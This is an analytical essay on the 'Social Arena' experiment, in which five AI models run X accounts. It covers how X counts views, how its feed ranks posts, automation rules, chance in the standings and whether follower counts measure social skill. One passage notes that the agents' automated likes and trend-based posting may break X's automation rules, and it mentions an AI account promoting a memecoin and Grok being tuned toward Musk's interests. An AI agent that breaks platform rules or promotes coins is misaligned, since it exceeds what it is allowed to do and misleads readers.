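According to X's *About view counts*, someone who sees a post on the web and again on a phone adds two views. Authors also add views when they look at their own posts, so an Arcada employee who logged in as Claude's agent and scrolled through its posts would slightly raise its score. Views of a post embedded in another website don't count.

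X's developer documentation lists reposts and quote posts as separate counts, so a total of reposts leaves out everyone who quoted a post to add a joke or an objection. Arcada compares views, likes and followers, so a post's spread through quotes would show up only as extra views.

All of these are counts of accounts or displays, and an account need not have a person behind it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 AI-controlled accounts that ran on X for 24 days in November 2024. The agents read the posts in their feeds and decided whether to like them or follow the posters. They encountered posts more than 200,000 times, and each encounter would normally count as a view by X's definition. That is more than the roughly 169,000 views that the accounts of the two leading agents, Claude and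 GPT, received together.

A follower count can also fall for reasons unrelated to the account's posts. In early April 2026, X users noticed sudden drops in their follower counts while the company was suspending bots, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, put the rate at up to 208 bots a minute, or about 300,000 a day if it continued. The suspensions came after the published Social Arena standings, so Grok's count may since have dropped if some of its 76 followers were bots.

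### What makes an audience organic

X uses "organic" in a narrow sense, for any views of a post that advertising didn't produce. If an owner has promoted a post as an advertisement, X can split its views into organic and promoted. Only the owner can request the split, and only for posts from the previous 30 days. Posts from Social Arena's opening day passed that limit in mid-February.

There is no sign that Arcada bought advertising for the agents, but an audience can come from other outside help that X would still call organic. Arcada promotes the accounts by showing them on a public website, and a news article about the competition also sends people to look at them. Someone who reads in the press that Grok is running an account and follows it out of curiosity adds one to the follower count, as does a space enthusiast who has never heard of Arcada and follows it because one of its posts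 was funny.

Only the space enthusiast's follow counts as organic here, because it did not come from payment, promotion or fame from elsewhere. The account has only 76 followers, so a few dozen people interested in the experiment or in Grok's name could make up much of its audience.

Traction also requires growth, which a single total can't show. Suppose two accounts both have 76 followers after four weeks. One gained 60 in the first week, then 10, 4 and 2. The other gained 5, then 10, 20 and 41. The first looks like an account that friends and curious visitors followed at launch and everyone else ignored. The second is still tiny, but its weekly gain roughly doubles, which is what early traction looks like. The Decoder gives follower numbers for only one date, so its figures would fit either pattern. The audiences were small, so the verdict of no *significant* traction is reasonable, but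 one of the accounts could have started to grow.

Daily records would help, especially if Arcada marked the days on which it publicised the project or an article appeared. A jump on those days followed by a flat line would suggest that outside attention caused the jump. Collecting the data would be cheap, since under the prices X introduced in April 2026, an owner could retrieve a list of 76 followers for less than eight cents.

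### How X fills a feed

Most new accounts need strangers to see their posts before they can gain followers. On X, this happens mainly in the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts the reader follows with posts from accounts they don't. The chronological Following feed shows posts from accounts the reader follows, so it doesn't help an account without followers. People can also find posts through searches, profiles and replies.

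The AI company xAI, which makes Grok and acquired X, first published the code behind the For You feed on 20 January 2026, five days after Social Arena opened. It released a major update on 15 May, according to a walkthrough by nisalrenuja (2026). The steps below follow the May version of xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). A February copy describes the same two sources of posts and the same kind of ranking model, but some details may have changed between February and May.

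1. When a reader opens the feed, X retrieves the reader's recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts the reader follows.
2. A component called Thunder collects recent posts from those accounts.
3. A component called Phoenix searches for suitable posts from everyone else. One neural network turns the reader's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The posts with the highest sums become candidates.
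4. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts that the reader has already seen, and anything from accounts that the reader has blocked or muted.
5. A ranking model predicts how likely the reader is to respond to each remaining post in fifteen different ways. These include liking it, replying, reposting, following the author, pausing to read, and blocking or reporting the author.
6. The software combines the predictions into one score.
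7. It then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow.
8. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed, after a final check for deleted posts, spam, violence and similar content.

The score in step 6 is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of response × predicted probability of response).

Responses such as likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. xAI's description doesn't give the weights, but Twitter's 2023 code release did. NYU's CSMaP reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that a like was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75.

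Suppose the model predicts that 1,000 similar readers would give a post 20 likes, two reposts and one reply. With these weights, the post scores 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 27 = 39 points per thousand readers. A post with 40 expected likes, two reposts and no replies scores 22. One expected reply adds more than twenty extra likes, so an account can gain reach by provoking replies.

The example shows how the formula works, but the current weights could be quite different. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often change such weights and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. It also found that negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", had a high weight. If many people mute accounts over obviously AI-written posts, the ranking model could learn to predict this and show such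 posts less often.

### Where a cold start hurts

An account has a cold start when it has no followers and no record for a recommender to use. The disadvantage is greatest in step 2. Thunder offers an account's posts only to its followers, so a new agent's posts reach nobody this way. Even when Grok had 76 followers, its posts could enter at most 76 people's feeds through Thunder, and they would still have to compete for a place there.

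That leaves Phoenix to match a post with strangers. It has plenty of information about a reader who has used X for years, but very little about how people respond to a new author. According to xAI's description, both the search and the ranking look up stored lists of numbers. In recommenders of this kind, an author's numbers usually come from past responses to their posts, so a newcomer's numbers carry little information. The company also says it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, and it lists no extra exposure for newcomers. A lack of responses could therefore keep a new account obscure, which would in turn limit the responses it gets.

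Posting every hour doesn't fully make up for this. The adjustment for repeated authors lowers an agent's score when several of its posts compete for the same reader's feed. Posting 24 times a day gives the agent more chances to reach different readers, but its chances with any one reader don't rise in proportion. Old posts also drop out, so a good post published while most interested readers are asleep may never reach them.

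An agent's topics also affect its chances. In the 2024 audit, Morosini and colleagues found that the For You feed showed more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts than the Following feed. An agent that writes about animal behavior, as GPT's did, may be at a disadvantage if the newer algorithm has kept that tendency. Gemini's agent wrote about technical AI topics. X has an unusually active AI community, but Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* describes it as a tiny part of the platform's users. AI is also a crowded subject on X. According to Search Engine Journal, when X removed a large group of spam accounts in July 2026, Bier said that most had been posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI. Their operators hoped to build audiences and then sell promotion to AI companies.

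There is little reason to think Grok had an advantage, even though its maker runs X and adapted the ranking model from Grok-1, an earlier version of Grok. The ranking model predicts what readers will do, and sharing a design with Grok doesn't make it favor Grok's writing. Grok's account also got far fewer views than Claude's and GPT's, so the standings give no evidence of favoritism in distribution.

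Researchers could use Morosini and colleagues' method to test much more directly whether the agents had equal chances. They could create reader accounts with a history of liking sport, space, animals or AI, open their For You feeds several times a day, and record how often each agent's posts appeared. If Claude's posts about sport reached sports fans fifty times as often as Grok's posts about space reached space fans, the view totals would partly reflect how X distributed the posts. But such a study might conflict with X's rules on automation, and Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic before running theirs.

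A paid subscription might also help a new account. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by up to four for readers who already followed them. xAI's 2026 description includes no such multiplier, but it lists the author's verification status among the information X retrieves about a post. The description doesn't cover how X uses that status, so a subscription could still affect reach. A subscription also lets software edit a post during the first hour, although an agent that wakes once an hour would have little time left to correct a mistake.

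The Decoder doesn't mention whether any of the agents had a subscription. If all five did, it would be harder to call their audiences unpaid. If only some did, the comparison between models would be unfair.

### What X allows automated accounts to do

X permits automated accounts, but its *Developer Guidelines* require the operator to turn on an "Automated" label, state in the profile that the account is a bot and who runs it, and link the account to one that a person manages. The label appears under the profile name and may also appear on posts, according to X's *About automated account labels*.

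The Decoder also does not report whether the Social Arena accounts carried this label. A label could deter people who dislike bots and attract people who are curious about them. If the profile names Arcada as the operator, readers can easily find out about the competition, which makes it harder to know why they followed the account.

The rules for individual actions are stricter. Software normally controls an account through X's application programming interface (API), which lets programs read and publish posts. The middle column below comes from X's *Automation rules* (2026), and the dates and prices come from X's *変更履歴* (2026), the Japanese version of its developer changelog.

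| Agent's action | Rule for automated accounts, April 2026 version | Change to the API in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Allowed, but not automatically about trending topics | From 20 April, $0.015 a post, or $0.20 with a link |
| Reply | Only to users who have invited contact, and AI reply bots need X's written approval | From 23 February, only if the other author has mentioned or quoted the account |
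| Like | Prohibited | From 20 April, no longer available |
| Share | Reposts and quotes allowed for information or entertainment, but not in bulk | From 20 April, quote posts no longer available |

The limits in the last column apply to self-serve plans, which developers can buy without a special contract. The restriction on replies doesn't affect Enterprise customers.

Social Arena's cycle may conflict with these rules. Each run starts with a list of trends, and X prohibits automated posts about trending topics. X also prohibits automated accounts from liking posts, which is one of the agents' four actions. This doesn't prove that Arcada broke the rules, because the published rules date from April and an earlier version may have differed. Arcada may also have had permission from X, and an agent can read the trends and write about something else.

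The change on 23 February came 39 days after the competition opened. The Decoder published its report sometime in February, so the new limit affected the standings for five days at most, and possibly not at all. The April changes came too late to affect them. The published standings therefore mostly or entirely cover a period when agents could still reply to strangers through the API.

Replying under the posts of larger accounts is one of the few ways for a newcomer to get noticed quickly. From 23 February, an agent on a self-serve plan could do this only after somebody had mentioned or quoted it, which rarely happens to an unknown account. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) notes that the limits apply only to software and that Bier called the campaign "Operation Kill the bots". If the agents' growth slowed in March, the new limit could be the cause, even if the models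 had improved.

Bier has also said that X will probably suspend accounts when no human is tapping the screen, "even if you're just experimenting", as Social Media Today reported. Taken literally, this would cover all five agents. But X's written rules allow accounts to automate through the API, while accounts that use software to operate the website directly risk permanent suspension, so the warning may mainly concern such software.

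The guidelines also prohibit developers from using the API to measure X's performance against its competitors, which could limit future versions of the test. If Arcada ran the same agents on Threads for comparison, X might regard that as prohibited benchmarking.

### Putting the views and followers in scale

If the competition had run for 30 days when the first standings appeared, each agent had gone through 720 hourly cycles. If Claude's agent also published one post per cycle, its 86,000 views average about 119 per post. Grok's 76 followers average about 2.5 a day.

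The posting rate is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed posting rate | Posts in 30 days | Claude's views per post | GPT's views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cycle | 720 | 119 | 115 |
| Every second cycle | 360 | 239 | 231 |
| Every fourth cycle | 180 | 478 | 461 |
| Once a day | 30 | 2,867 | 2,767 |

An average of 119 views is small for a platform that had 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026, according to Axios. It is about one view for every million users. An average of 2,867 would be a good result for an unknown account, and would make it more surprising that so few viewers followed. A total also doesn't show how evenly the views were spread. If one post had 50,000 views, all the others together would have only 36,000.

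Replies have view counts too. If Arcada's totals include reply views, an agent could have gained many of its views by replying to famous accounts, whose readers had come for the original posts. Those views would be weak evidence that X recommended the agent's own posts.

Even so, the leading agents did reach strangers. Claude had at most 75 followers. If all 75 had followed it from the first hour and seen each of its 720 posts once, they would have produced 54,000 views. But the account started with no followers, and few people see everything an account posts. If its following had grown steadily from 0 to 75, the total would have been about 27,000, even if followers saw every new post. Assuming the longest possible period of 44 days raises these figures to about 79,000 and 40,000, still short of Claude's 86,000 views. Repeat viewing could explain part of the difference, but most of Claude's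 views very probably came from people who didn't follow it.

The same reasoning applies to GPT. The two accounts' posts were shown tens of thousands of times to people who could have followed them but didn't, so a cold start doesn't fully explain why they had so few followers. Poor matching might still explain it, if X showed the posts to people with no interest in the subject. Grok, Gemini and GLM had far fewer views, so lack of exposure remains a plausible explanation for them.

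### What would a new human account achieve?

Grok's agent's following of 76 looks less small next to those of ordinary users. In a 2019 study of American adults on Twitter, the Pew Research Center found that the median user had 25 followers, and that the median among the most active tenth was nearly 400. Grok's agent passed the overall median within weeks.

However, the comparison has serious flaws. Many of Pew's users had been on the site for years, and the typical one wrote only two tweets a month, while an agent could write 24 in a day. But people usually bring friends and colleagues to the site, and an agent has none. The platform has also changed a great deal since 2019.

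Advice from people who have built large followings is no better as a baseline, because people who posted diligently for a month and gave up with few followers rarely write guides. A proper human baseline would need new accounts under invented names, limited to one action an hour. Several people should take part, since one very funny or very dull writer would distort the result.

The human accounts should also operate under the same restrictions. If people replied through the app while the agents used the API, the people could reply to strangers after 23 February and most agents could not. Arcada could instead have people write the posts and software publish them through the API, with the same label on every profile. The main difference between the accounts would then be the writer. The agents' results would be respectable if the typical human account gained 40 followers in a month, but weak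 if it gained 800.

### AI accounts that did find an audience

Truth Terminal shows that an AI account can become popular on X, and how hard it is to tell whether that popularity is organic. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, started the account in 2024 with a language model he had fine-tuned, partly on conversations between AI models. The account wrote strange, often obscene posts about memes and an invented religion, and it eventually had more than 200,000 followers.

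People contributed a good deal to this. Ayrey shaped the model and, early on, approved its posts before they went out. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen, who had found the account on X, gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, which brought it to the attention of the technology world. In October an unknown person created a cryptocurrency named after one of its jokes. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin. Its market value passed $1 billion that autumn, and thousands of traders then had a financial reason to read the account's posts.

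Andreessen's attention is harder to classify. It brought the account fame that it could not have gained alone, but he noticed the account because of its posts. It is sensible to count this as organic, since audiences on X normally grow when someone with a larger audience discovers an account and talks about it. If Ayrey and Andreessen had arranged to publicise the account, that would have been promotion. Nobody had to pay the followers who came because of the coin, but many of them were watching their investment, so their number is weak evidence of how much people enjoyed the posts.

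Truth Terminal also had help that Social Arena's rules exclude, from one person who cared about it, chose among its outputs and gave it an eccentric voice from the beginning. Its success therefore doesn't show that an unattended agent with a shared prompt could do the same. Five such agents failed to take off within weeks, but their models may still have the ability.

AI Village, a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage began in April 2025, has a setup closer to Social Arena's. Several models each have their own computer and share a group chat, while visitors watch them on a website. In their first project, the agents chose a charity and raised about $2,000 for it. They publicised the campaign on social media, including X. The organisers had set the goal, and visitors could write to the agents in the chat and offer advice.

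The agents therefore had a potential audience on X from the start, because people who already followed the experiment could look up their accounts. Donors may have given because they found it remarkable that an AI was asking. A follower gained through the experiment reflects interest in AI Village at least as much as interest in the posts. Social Arena has the same problem, on a smaller scale, as long as its website directs visitors to the accounts. Arcada could reduce it by publishing only the accounts' totals on the site, without their names, for the first month.

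## How much of the ranking could be chance

In the February standings, Claude's agent led GPT's by about 3,000 views, or 3.6%. If Arcada wiped both accounts and ran the competition again with the same models and the same prompt, the order might come out the other way round. One account per model can't show how likely that is. An account's total reflects both the strength of its model and its own luck, so

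gap between two accounts = difference in strength + difference in luck.

The standings show the gaps between accounts, but not how much of those gaps is due to luck. A second Claude account would help, because any gap between two accounts run by the same model would be luck. Social Arena has no such pair, so an estimate of the luck has to start from what researchers know about posts in general.

### How much a month's views would vary

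Most posts get few views and a handful get very many. The standard way to describe such numbers is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the views follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 2, about two-thirds of posts get between a seventh of the median views and seven times the median. The mean is then also about seven times the median, because the few hits pull it up.

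Under the lognormal assumption, if Claude's agent averaged 119 views over 720 hourly posts, half of those posts would have had 16 views or fewer. About three would have had more than 3,000 views each, a number equal to Claude's entire lead over GPT. The most-viewed post of the month would typically have had around 8,000.

The variation in the totals follows in three steps, with each standard deviation given as a share of the average:

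1. A single post varies by √(e⁴ − 1), or about 7.3 times its mean.
2. The total over 720 independent posts varies by 7.3/√720, or about 27%.
3. The gap between two equally good accounts varies by √2 × 27%, or about 39%.

The reported gap of 3.6% is less than a tenth of that. In most reruns, two copies of the same model would finish further apart than Claude and GPT did.

More posts would reduce the noise, but only slowly. Each account would need about 43,000 posts, or nearly five years of hourly posting, for a true difference of 10% to equal two standard deviations. Even then, the measured gap would fall short of two standard deviations about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take roughly ten years, and most of these models had successors within weeks.

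The spread of 2 is an assumption, though two datasets suggest it is reasonable. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023) gives a median of 7 views per tweet, with about 0.5% of tweets above 1,000. A lognormal distribution with those properties has a log standard deviation of about 1.9. But these tweets came from many accounts, so part of the spread reflects differences between large and small accounts.

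*The Single-File Test* (Cabezas Palacios, 2026) followed a single X account from December 2025 to early February 2026. Its 17 posts all had the same format, a video comparing small web applications that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude had coded. Their views in the first 24 hours ranged from 214 to 206,661. If the natural log of views follows a bell curve, 17 posts would usually span about 3.6 standard deviations, so this range again implies a standard deviation of about 1.9. But this account already had thousands of followers, and a new one might behave differently.

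A smaller spread would shorten the wait considerably:

| Log standard deviation | Total over 720 posts varies by | Gap between equal accounts varies by | Posts per account to detect a 10% difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | about 1,400 (two months) |
| 1.5 | 11% | 15% | about 6,800 (nine months) |
| 2 | 27% | 39% | about 43,000 (nearly five years) |

Claude's 3.6% lead over GPT is within the noise in every row. For a lead that size to reach two standard deviations, about two-thirds of all posts would have to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the median, which would be an unusually even spread for X.

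Grok's lead in followers is hard to judge because The Decoder gives no exact counts for the other four models. If people decided to follow independently of one another, Grok's count of 76 would have a standard deviation of about √76, or 9, across reruns. A rival's count would vary too, so the rival would need about 53 followers or fewer for the gap between them to be at least two standard deviations.

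### Posts on one account share their luck

The calculation treats the 720 posts as separate trials, but an account's early posts can affect how its later ones do. Someone who follows an account on its third day may see its posts on the tenth, and every early like gives X's recommender more data. *Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks?* (2025) describes this kind of feedback on Facebook, where an influencer's posts tended to get more likes when the influencer was already in a popular period. An account that is lucky in its first week can therefore benefit for the rest of the month.

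Even a slight resemblance between posts on the same account matters a great deal. If any two of them have an average correlation of ρ, the variation in the total over *n* posts grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.01, which is too small to notice by looking at the posts, and *n* = 720, the factor is about 2.9, so the total varies by 78% instead of 27%. Publishing more posts hardly helps, because the variation never falls below 73%.

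Bad luck can also affect many posts at once. On Cabezas Palacios's account, views fell as the number of followers rose, with a correlation of −0.83. Followers accumulated over time, so this mostly means later posts did worse, perhaps because the novelty wore off or X changed what it showed people. Part of the wide spread among those 17 posts therefore came from a slow decline, which averaging over more posts from the same weeks wouldn't remove.

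Early success carries forward within a single news story too, although not always. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) tests how well the first tweets about a story predict whether it will spread further than the median story. It measures the chance that the prediction ranks a widely spread story above a less successful one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For genuine news, that chance rose from 0.578 after one tweet to 0.727 after ten. For fake news, the gain was smaller, and predictions of which stories would reach the top 5% got worse as more tweets came in.

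### The same songs in eight separate worlds

The obvious way to measure luck is to run the same history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Most of the participants came from a site popular with teenagers.

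The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. In the independent group, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, people also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and what happened in one had no effect on the others.

The two experiments of this kind had 7,149 and 7,192 participants. The first showed the songs in random order, while the second listed them by popularity in each social world. Each world had about 700 visitors, and the average song got only 17 to 21 downloads there, similar in scale to the agents' follower counts.

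Counts that small would differ somewhat even if nobody influenced anybody. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues made the independent group twice as large, split it randomly in half 1,000 times, and compared each song's share of the downloads in the two halves. In both experiments, a song's share differed more between social worlds than between these halves. Popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads in every social world than in the independent group.

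Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs by popularity. This comparison is less reliable than those within each experiment because 36% of participants in the first experiment were female, compared with 74% in the second, though the researchers doubted that this mattered much.

Quality still had some effect. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the site inverted the popularity counts so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

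X resembles the second Music Lab experiment more than the first, since it displays like counts and puts the posts it predicts people will respond to at the top. Early luck could matter more on X, because it hides most posts from most people, whereas visitors to Music Lab could see all 48 songs. But luck could also matter less, because an agent that reads its own figures can, unlike a song, change after a bad first week by dropping a subject that isn't working.

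Social Arena is a single run with five models. Claude came first in views, but if the models are close in quality, Music Lab gives little reason to expect the same order in another run.

### How much of a post's success is predictable

Music Lab shows that luck matters, but not how much it matters on a real social network. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to measure this on Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and predicted how often each would be retweeted using only what was known before it was posted. They trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

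Their measure was R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Information available | R² |
|---|---|
| Content of the tweet, including how well the same link had done before | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as followers and age of the account | nearly 0.2 |
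| The above plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| Everything, on the tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

The user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the predictors combined. The five agents started with no past success or followers, so the best predictors in the study would have been useless at first.

More than half of the variation remained unexplained, but not all of that is luck. The content measures covered things like the subject, the linked website and the time of posting, but none of them measured how good a joke was. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026), which describes a model of popularity on Reddit, suggests what such measures miss. The model had the most trouble recognising viral posts that spread through a community's own humour, through outrage or because readers saw themselves in them. A social media agent's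 skill might lie in writing such posts.

Martin and colleagues therefore also simulated a network of 7 million users, where everything could be known in advance. They ran 8 billion simulated posts, each with a known starting user and a known catchiness, meaning the average number of further people each sharer would get to share it. When all posts were equally catchy, perfect knowledge gave an R² of about 0.93 under realistic settings. When catchiness varied by just 15% from post to post, R² fell to 0.60, probably because catchier posts have larger and more erratic outcomes. So luck still mattered a good deal even when a forecaster knew exactly how catchy each post was. The exact figures depend on a very simple model of how people share posts.

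The unexplained half applies to single posts, not directly to an account's monthly total, because averaging over hundreds of posts removes some of this luck. Luck matters most when one or two posts supply much of the total.

Newer work hasn't solved the problem. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (Koong and Karniadakis, 2026) modelled engagement with 348 posts on X over their first 24 hours. It rescaled each post's engagement to between 0 and 1, so the model describes the shape of the growth but not its size. When given the true figure at the start of each of four periods in those 24 hours, the model closely reproduced 64% of the curves it hadn't seen in training, compared with 44% for the best older method. Cabezas Palacios tried to predict size from measures such as how long the AI models had reasoned and the tempo of the video's soundtrack. The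 predictions were worse than guessing the average, but the study had only 17 posts, which is too few to settle much.

### What the larger gap supports

The Decoder doesn't give view totals for Gemini, Grok and GLM. If each had 10,000 views, for example, and luck affected each account independently and by as much as assumed above, the three would almost never fall so far behind Claude and GPT by chance alone. So something about the accounts very probably differed.

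The gap could come from the quality of the writing. Claude and GPT could also have posted more often, replied under famous people's posts or chosen subjects with larger audiences. All of these would be the models' own decisions, but only some would count as social skill. An early accident could also have opened the gap, if a large account happened to share one post in the first week and the benefits kept accumulating. The standings are also a single snapshot, and in Zhang and colleagues' trading contest, a snapshot like this misled anyone who trusted the early leader.

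### Designs that separate a model from its luck

A test is easiest to repeat when it is a game that can be restarted. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), 49 language models played 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor*. In each game, seven models with anonymous labels play five rounds, and in each round they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. The ranking extends the Bradley-Terry formula to seven players, so a model's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of all seven.

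Murphy publishes a 95% credible interval for each strength, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. GPT-5.5 came first with 5.64 and an interval from 3.73 to 7.97. GPT-5.2, which also runs a Social Arena account, came second with 3.10, just ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Even after about 250 games each, the probability that GPT-5.2 is the stronger of the two is only about 66%. One model had played a single game, and its interval ran from 0.02 to 3.35, wide enough to include the estimates of all the others except the leader. The Social Arena models have only one account each, so their results are similarly uncertain.

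The intervals account only for chance variation between games. Murphy found that eliminated models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company. A model's result therefore depends partly on which other models are playing, and the ranking method ignores this bias. The voters are also AI models, and winning their votes may have little to do with appealing to people on X.

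Arcada can't restart X to repeat the test, but it could open several accounts for each model. Five accounts per model would allow a test that assumes nothing about how views are distributed. If two models were equally good, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five accounts of the one named in advance would finish above all five of the other. With one account each, the chance would be 1 in 2.

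Measuring small differences would still be expensive. If an account's total varies by 78%, twenty accounts per model would be enough to detect a difference of about 50%, but detecting a 10% difference would take nearly 500 per model. A hundred accounts posting hourly would cost about $1,080 a month at the price X has charged since April for posts without links, plus the cost of running the models. X's campaign against bots might be a greater obstacle than the cost.

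Rotation would need fewer accounts. Over five periods, each of the five models could run each of the five accounts once, so every model would have a turn with the luckiest account and in the quietest week of news. Arcada would then compare the followers gained in each period instead of the totals. However, a model would inherit followers who had come for another model's posts, and a sports account that switched to posting about octopuses might lose followers even if the new model posted well. Any human-run accounts added for comparison would need the same repetition.

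Arcada could improve the test somewhat with the present five accounts by publishing each post's view count and recalculating the standings without each account's best post. If Claude and GPT changed places, readers would know that the lead had depended on a single post.

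## Persona, taste and cultural fluency

Even if the agents acted on their own, X gave all five a fair chance, and the gaps between them were too large to be luck, the standings would reveal social skill only if views, likes and followers measure it. Researchers call this construct validity, or how well a score measures what its makers say it measures. A bathroom scale's numbers are precise but have little construct validity as a measure of fitness. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that without construct validity a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

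"Social skill" covers at least three qualities here:

- Persona is the consistent voice and set of interests that an account shows.
- Taste is the ability to tell better from worse among the things one could post, and to drop the weak ones.
- Cultural fluency is knowing how a particular group will take a post, including what it finds funny, stale or offensive this week.

An account can have a persona, taste or cultural fluency without having the other two. A bank's account may sound the same every day but never post anything worth reading. Someone new to a country may have excellent taste but miss a joke that everyone else is making.

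### What each count could track

View counts are almost useless for judging persona, because a stranger who sees only one post can't compare it with the account's other posts. View counts are indirectly related to taste and fluency, since X shows a post to more people when it predicts they will respond.

Of the available counts, likes come closest to measuring taste, because each one is a reader's reaction to a particular post. A like doesn't show whether the reader appreciated a well-chosen subject or a well-timed joke, but a skilled account should manage both. The Decoder gives no totals for likes, so the published standings lack this measure.

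People follow an account when they expect to like its future posts, so follower count is the best of the three counts for judging persona. Claude got many views but few followers. Its posts may have done well individually without giving people a reason to return, or X may have shown them to the wrong people.

Other studies test persona and cultural fluency more directly. *PersonaArena*, by Shi, Lian and colleagues, puts models in simulated social situations to see how well they keep up a persona, without having to attract an audience. *Can you out-predict the AI?* had 27 models predict how 1,511 real people would react to social media posts, which is close to a pure test of cultural fluency. But writing posts people like takes more than predicting their reactions.

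Arcada could check its counts by asking people interested in each subject to rank the five accounts from their posts, with names and like counts removed. The chance of this ranking exactly matching the follower ranking by luck would be 1 in 120.

### Why each agent has its own subject

By February, Grok's agent was posting mostly about Elon Musk and space travel, Claude's about sports, Gemini's about technical AI topics and GPT's about animal behavior. The Decoder doesn't mention a favorite subject for GLM. It calls animal behavior GPT's "current" obsession, so the subject may have changed since.

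The Decoder writes that the agents run with different "personalities", although all five have the same system prompt. The personalities may have emerged as five different models followed the same instructions, or Arcada may have described each character somewhere else, such as in a profile or a notes file. Arcada says the agents have to develop their own taste and topics, which favors the first explanation.

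In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen open models neutral openings such as "Actually," let them continue, and found that model families have favorite subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, Meta's Llama models leaned toward literature, and DeepSeek's wrote about religion more often than the others. But none of these models competes in Social Arena, and Kwon and Zou left out the usual chat formatting because with it the models tended to ask what the user wanted. They also found that a model's favorite subjects were a poor guide to its abilities. GPT-OSS, for example, hardly ever wrote about law but isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests.

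The situation also matters. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models "free time" with web search and a computer for running code. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successors of two Social Arena entrants, both drifted toward mathematical pictures and simulations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. If Claude had a fixed love of sports, it would probably have shown some sign of it there.

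**Early choices.** A model picks its words partly at random. If it then sees its own past posts, it may continue with whatever it happened to start with. Imagine an agent with four possible subjects and no preference among them, which chooses subject *i* for its next post with probability

(1 + earlier posts on *i*) / (4 + all earlier posts).

This is a Pólya urn, a standard model of how chance can reinforce itself. In the long run, the leading subject takes about 52% of the posts on average, and in half of all runs a single subject takes more than half. The account would seem to have a passion for one subject, but a second copy of the same model would probably have a different one. The formula assumes strong reinforcement, so the effect would be weaker for an agent given little of its own history.

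The first choice may also be less random than it seems. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version trained further to follow instructions. Both answered each open prompt, such as a request to think of a food, fifty times. The instruction-trained version concentrated on fewer answers in every domain.

Each cycle starts with a list of trending topics, and the competition opened during the American football playoffs, when sports were widely discussed. If all five agents saw the same list, trends alone can't explain why only Claude settled on sports. If X tailored the list to each account, an early sports post could have led X to show that agent more sports.

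Arcada may have set up the accounts with different names, profiles or first posts. Even a shared prompt can affect models differently. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that models have strong, repeatable preferences among equally good options, but that seemingly unimportant changes in a question can radically alter those preferences. A reworded prompt might therefore have led Claude to post about a different subject, such as cooking.

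Arcada could separate these explanations by opening several new accounts for each model and changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Expected result with new accounts | Change that should alter the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Accounts run by one model mostly choose the same subject | Putting a different model on the account |
| Early choices | Accounts run by one model choose different subjects | Giving the agent another account's post history |
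| Trends | Subjects follow the list of the day | Giving the agent an old or shuffled list |
| Set-up | Subjects follow the profile or the wording of the prompt | Swapping profiles or rewording the prompt |

If five new Claude accounts each picked at random from four equally likely subjects, the probability that all five would choose sports would be 1 in 1,024. The accounts should start in different weeks because a single tournament could otherwise lead them all to choose sports.

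### Grok and Elon Musk

The Decoder connects the Grok agent's choice of topics to earlier reports that xAI had adjusted Grok to favor things Musk likes. There have been at least three public episodes, and they don't all seem to have the same cause.

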